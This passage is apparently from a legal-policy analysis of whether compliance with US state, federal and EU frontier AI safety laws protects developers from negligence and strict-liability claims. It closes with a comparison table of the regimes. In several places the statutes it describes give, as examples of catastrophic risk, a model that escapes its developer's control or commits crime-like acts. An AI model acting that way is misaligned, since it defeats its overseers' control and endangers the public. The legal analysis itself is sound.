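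No developer could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe. Some people in the industry want the American government to cover liabilities beyond what companies can pay. That would help victims, but a developer that expected the government to pay would have no more reason to prevent the catastrophe than one that expected to go bankrupt.

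## What AI statutes and bills say about liability after compliance

If a statute makes compliance a complete defence, a developer that complies may owe its victims nothing, even if it can afford to compensate them. None of the four main frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois had enacted by late 2026 appears to create such a defence. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would have barred claims over the largest disasters, but it stalled in committee. Congress could change the rules in every state, because federal law can preempt state tort claims.

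### State laws that leave liability in place

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident might involve a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

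Under SB 53's savings clause, the act's duties add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Victims can therefore still sue for negligence, and a court can find that due care required more than the developer's framework did.

The developer chooses its own level of risk. Its framework must describe how it decides that a model is dangerous and what safeguards it then applies, but no agency has to approve these choices. Compliance shows only that the developer wrote a plan and followed it. By Geistfeld's reasoning, compliance should count for little in court, because no regulator has weighed the precautions that the victims say were missing. It should count for even less in a lawsuit over a chatbot user's suicide, because the framework only has to cover catastrophic risks.

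Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, which caps them at $1 million per violation. Suppose the developer in the original example promises in its framework to spend $10 million on care but spends only $4 million. It saves $6 million and risks a $1 million penalty, so the penalty alone would not make it keep its promise. If it has ample assets, it also expects to pay $20 million in damages for negligence, which would be enough to make it keep the promise.

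Victims might also be able to use a developer's broken promise in court. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to depart from its own framework, and under California's Evidence Code, courts presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was designed to prevent. A court would have to decide whether SB 53, a transparency law, was also designed to prevent injuries. The legislature's finding that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models" offers some support for that reading. But if courts accept this argument, developers will have a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

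Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Act has almost the same savings clause as California's law. It also states that it creates no private right of action, so nobody can sue a developer merely for breaking the Act, though a person injured by a model can still sue for negligence.

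The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's law contains the same bar on private suits, while California's has no comparable statement.

The Illinois Act's framework and audit requirements begin in 2028. The auditor must check whether the developer complied with them, but does not have to judge whether the developer's safety plan is good enough. The Act does not specify how much weight a court should give the audit. A favourable report would be weak evidence that the developer took due care, because a developer can comply fully with an inadequate plan.

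An unfavourable report could be much more useful to victims. The auditor must describe any material departures from the requirements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so the evidence should still exist if an accident leads to a lawsuit.

Other evidence will be harder to find. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours in Illinois and 15 days in California, but both states exempt these reports from their public records laws. Galasso and Luo found that hidden reports about medical devices did not make lawsuits more likely. Victims' lawyers can ask a court for a developer's documents after they sue, but they first need enough information to bring a case.

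New York's governor signed amendments to the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's finding about due care and has a section called "Duties and obligations", the same title as Illinois's savings clause. Ordinary tort claims therefore probably survive compliance in New York too.

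### California's SB 813 and the weight of an audit

California came closer to protecting compliant developers in an early version of SB 813. The state would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models as safe. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Ball suggests a similar presumption for accidents too large for his full liability shield to cover.

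This presumption might have changed less than it seems to, because victims suing for negligence already have to prove that the developer was careless. It would have mattered most when they had little evidence beyond the accident itself. It would not have helped a developer facing strict liability, because reasonable care is no defence there.

Legislators removed the presumption before the governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for approving expert auditors by the start of 2028. Developers do not have to hire one. If a developer does and is later sued over harm from its AI, the fact that an audit took place under one of the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

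SB 813 thus writes the American default rule on compliance into statute for audits. Its effect on safety will depend on how much juries trust the auditors. Jurors may have reason to be cautious, because the developer can choose and pay the auditor, although the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

The agency must also announce that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI model. This should make it harder for a developer to argue to a jury that California had approved its level of risk.

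### The Illinois bill that would have ended claims

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have almost completely shielded developers from claims for "critical harms". The term covered cases in which a frontier model helped cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the AI itself that would be a crime if a human did it.

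To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its assessments of the model's risks. It would lose the shield only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, not merely negligently. By comparison, Ball's proposed shield would not protect a grossly negligent developer.

As in California, the developer would choose its own danger thresholds. Its protocol would need only a "high-level summary" of the developer's testing and safeguards, and examples of what the developer might do if a model crossed a threshold. If the developer did not foresee that a new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated, it could keep the shield without publishing anything for the new model.

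A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by agreeing to let a US federal agency evaluate its models. The agency did not have to find the models safe. Another clause treated a developer as compliant if it followed another state's substantially similar safety framework. A developer that complied with California's SB 53 might therefore have gained immunity in Illinois, although SB 53 gives none.

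The bill's supporters could reasonably defend some of these features. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from testing for dangers, because the results may help victims sue. A shield would remove this disincentive for critical harms and reward developers for publishing their assessments. The bill would also have limited conflicting rules by accepting other governments' standards and expiring if Congress passed overlapping requirements. Even without a shield, liability does little to prevent the very largest catastrophes.

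But the shield began at $1 billion, far below what the richest developers could pay, so the bill would have removed liability for many accidents that the threat of liability could have helped prevent. It also offered victims no compensation in return, whereas the vaccine programme and the Price-Anderson Act do.

The fixed threshold would also have given a rich developer less reason to contain a large accident as it grew. A negligent developer whose AI agent carried out a cyberattack could owe $900 million if the attack did that much damage, but nothing if the damage reached $1 billion. One version of Ball's scheme does the opposite by protecting developers from claims over small accidents but not large ones.

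PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that OpenAI had mostly opposed restrictive bills before it supported SB 3444, which critics considered unusually permissive. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then returned it to the Assignments committee on 22 May. Six weeks later, Illinois enacted SB 315, which leaves liability in place.

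### Federal bills and two kinds of preemption

Congress could stop states from regulating frontier AI without ending tort claims. If it barred states from requiring safety frameworks, California could no longer enforce SB 53, and that law's savings clause would probably become irrelevant. But victims could still sue for negligence unless the federal statute also overrode that right, because it comes from judge-made law, not from SB 53.

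Small differences in wording can determine whether a federal statute does that. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court held that a clause barring additional state "requirements" for medical devices also barred tort claims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a boating safety statute did not bar a tort claim. That statute barred any conflicting state "law or regulation" and had a savings clause. A man whose wife had been killed by a boat's propeller could sue over the engine's lack of a propeller guard, although the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided against it.

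Even with a savings clause, courts can bar a claim that conflicts with a federal rule, as in *Geier*. They are more likely to do so if a regulator deliberately gave companies a choice of precautions and the claim would make a company liable for choosing one of them.

The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft they released in June 2026 that would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three states' frontier developer laws.

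Obernolte and Trahan introduced the revised bill a month later. It requires safety frameworks and independent assessments but still preempts state safeguards, according to *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* by ARI, an advocacy group that objects to the preemption. A co-sponsor argues that uniform standards are better than fifty sets of state rules in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. In September 2026, the bill was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

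The argument for uniform standards supports preempting state regulation more strongly than preempting tort claims. Strict liability requires no particular precaution, as Weil argues, so it cannot impose conflicting requirements on developers. Negligence verdicts can differ from state to state, but a developer could comply with all of them by meeting the strictest standard. If Congress wants uniform regulation without a liability shield, it can preempt the states' disclosure rules and expressly preserve tort claims.

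Anthropic has also shown members of Congress a draft bill. Under the draft, developers would test their models and publish safety plans, and registered evaluators would review them. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. All three are forms of regulation, so the draft as reported does not appear to end claims for damages.

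The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. After an accident, a developer should not succeed in arguing that the government effectively approved a model by not trying to block it, because the government would have had no power to act on smaller or less immediate risks. *Sprietsma* also suggests that a regulator's failure to act does not prevent a court from requiring more care.

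Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would expand liability. She released it in March 2026 and had not formally introduced it by 24 March, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Victims could sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty over physical, financial, psychological and other harms. They would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed if the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable". This could help victims of frontier AI, who may be unable to show how a developer could have built a safer model.

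Her draft would also make developers submit advanced models for federal evaluation or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Its general savings clause protects "a body of common law", so passing an evaluation would not automatically defeat a state tort claim. A business that substantially modified an AI product would take on a developer's liability, and contracts could not unreasonably limit what either company owed.

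Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The article does not mention any liability provisions.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI but leaves compensation for victims to other laws, and it keeps victims' rights under product liability law intact. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks such as large-scale accidents and misuse. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice drawn up under Article 56. The code lets them define their own criteria for acceptable risk. The European Commission supervises developers and can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers do not need its approval before releasing one.

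The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects, even if they were not negligent. Member states must write these rules into national law.

A victim normally has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. But a court must presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption. The victim still has to prove causation, although a court can presume that too if the harm is typical of the defect or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

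The presumption should be easiest to use against AI systems that breach the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk uses, such as medical devices. It is less clear whether courts will treat a frontier developer's broader duty to reduce catastrophic risks as a product safety requirement. A developer that breaks only the voluntary code has not broken a mandatory rule.

A court takes safety requirements into account when it decides whether a product is defective, but a compliant product can still be defective. Compliance frees the manufacturer from liability only if obeying the law caused the defect. Suppose a regulation requires a $4 million safeguard, and a $10 million safeguard would have prevented the accident. The developer cannot use this defence, because the regulation did not stop it from installing the better safeguard.

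Another defence may help frontier developers more. It applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, so it could matter a great deal for AI models that fail in unexpected ways. For products that remain under the manufacturer's control, however, the relevant knowledge includes what scientists learn after release. A developer that runs its AI model on its own servers therefore has a reason to keep looking for dangers and to install safeguards discovered later.

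The directive also no longer lets national governments cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defective products. But it covers only certain harms to individuals, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. A company that lost $1 billion in an AI-assisted cyberattack would have to sue under a contract or other national law.

A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who had to prove fault under national law. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a developer's fault caused an AI system's harmful output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. The withdrawal did not create a compliance defence.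 De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci found that most European legal systems already let courts require more care than regulators do.

### The regimes compared

| Law or proposal | Status | Who chooses the risk level | Does liability survive compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer | Yes, under a savings clause |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; criteria due by 2028 | No state approval; audits are voluntary | Yes, and an audit counts as evidence |
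| New York RAISE Act | Enforceable from January 2027 | Developer | Probably, under ordinary tort law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | Developer | Yes, under a savings clause |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Stalled in committee in May 2026 | Developer | Not for critical harms, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committee in September 2026 | Safety frameworks with outside assessment; government can halt dangerous models | Depends on the scope of its preemption |
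| Anthropic's draft | Circulating in November 2026 | Developer, but a judge can halt a model that poses an extreme risk | Apparently, since the reported preemption covers only regulation |
| Blackburn's draft | Discussion draft in March 2026 | Federal evaluation required | Yes, and it adds new claims |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz's draft | Reported in late 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |
| EU AI Act and Product Liability Directive | Directive covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Developer, under Commission supervision | Yes, unless obeying the law caused the defect |
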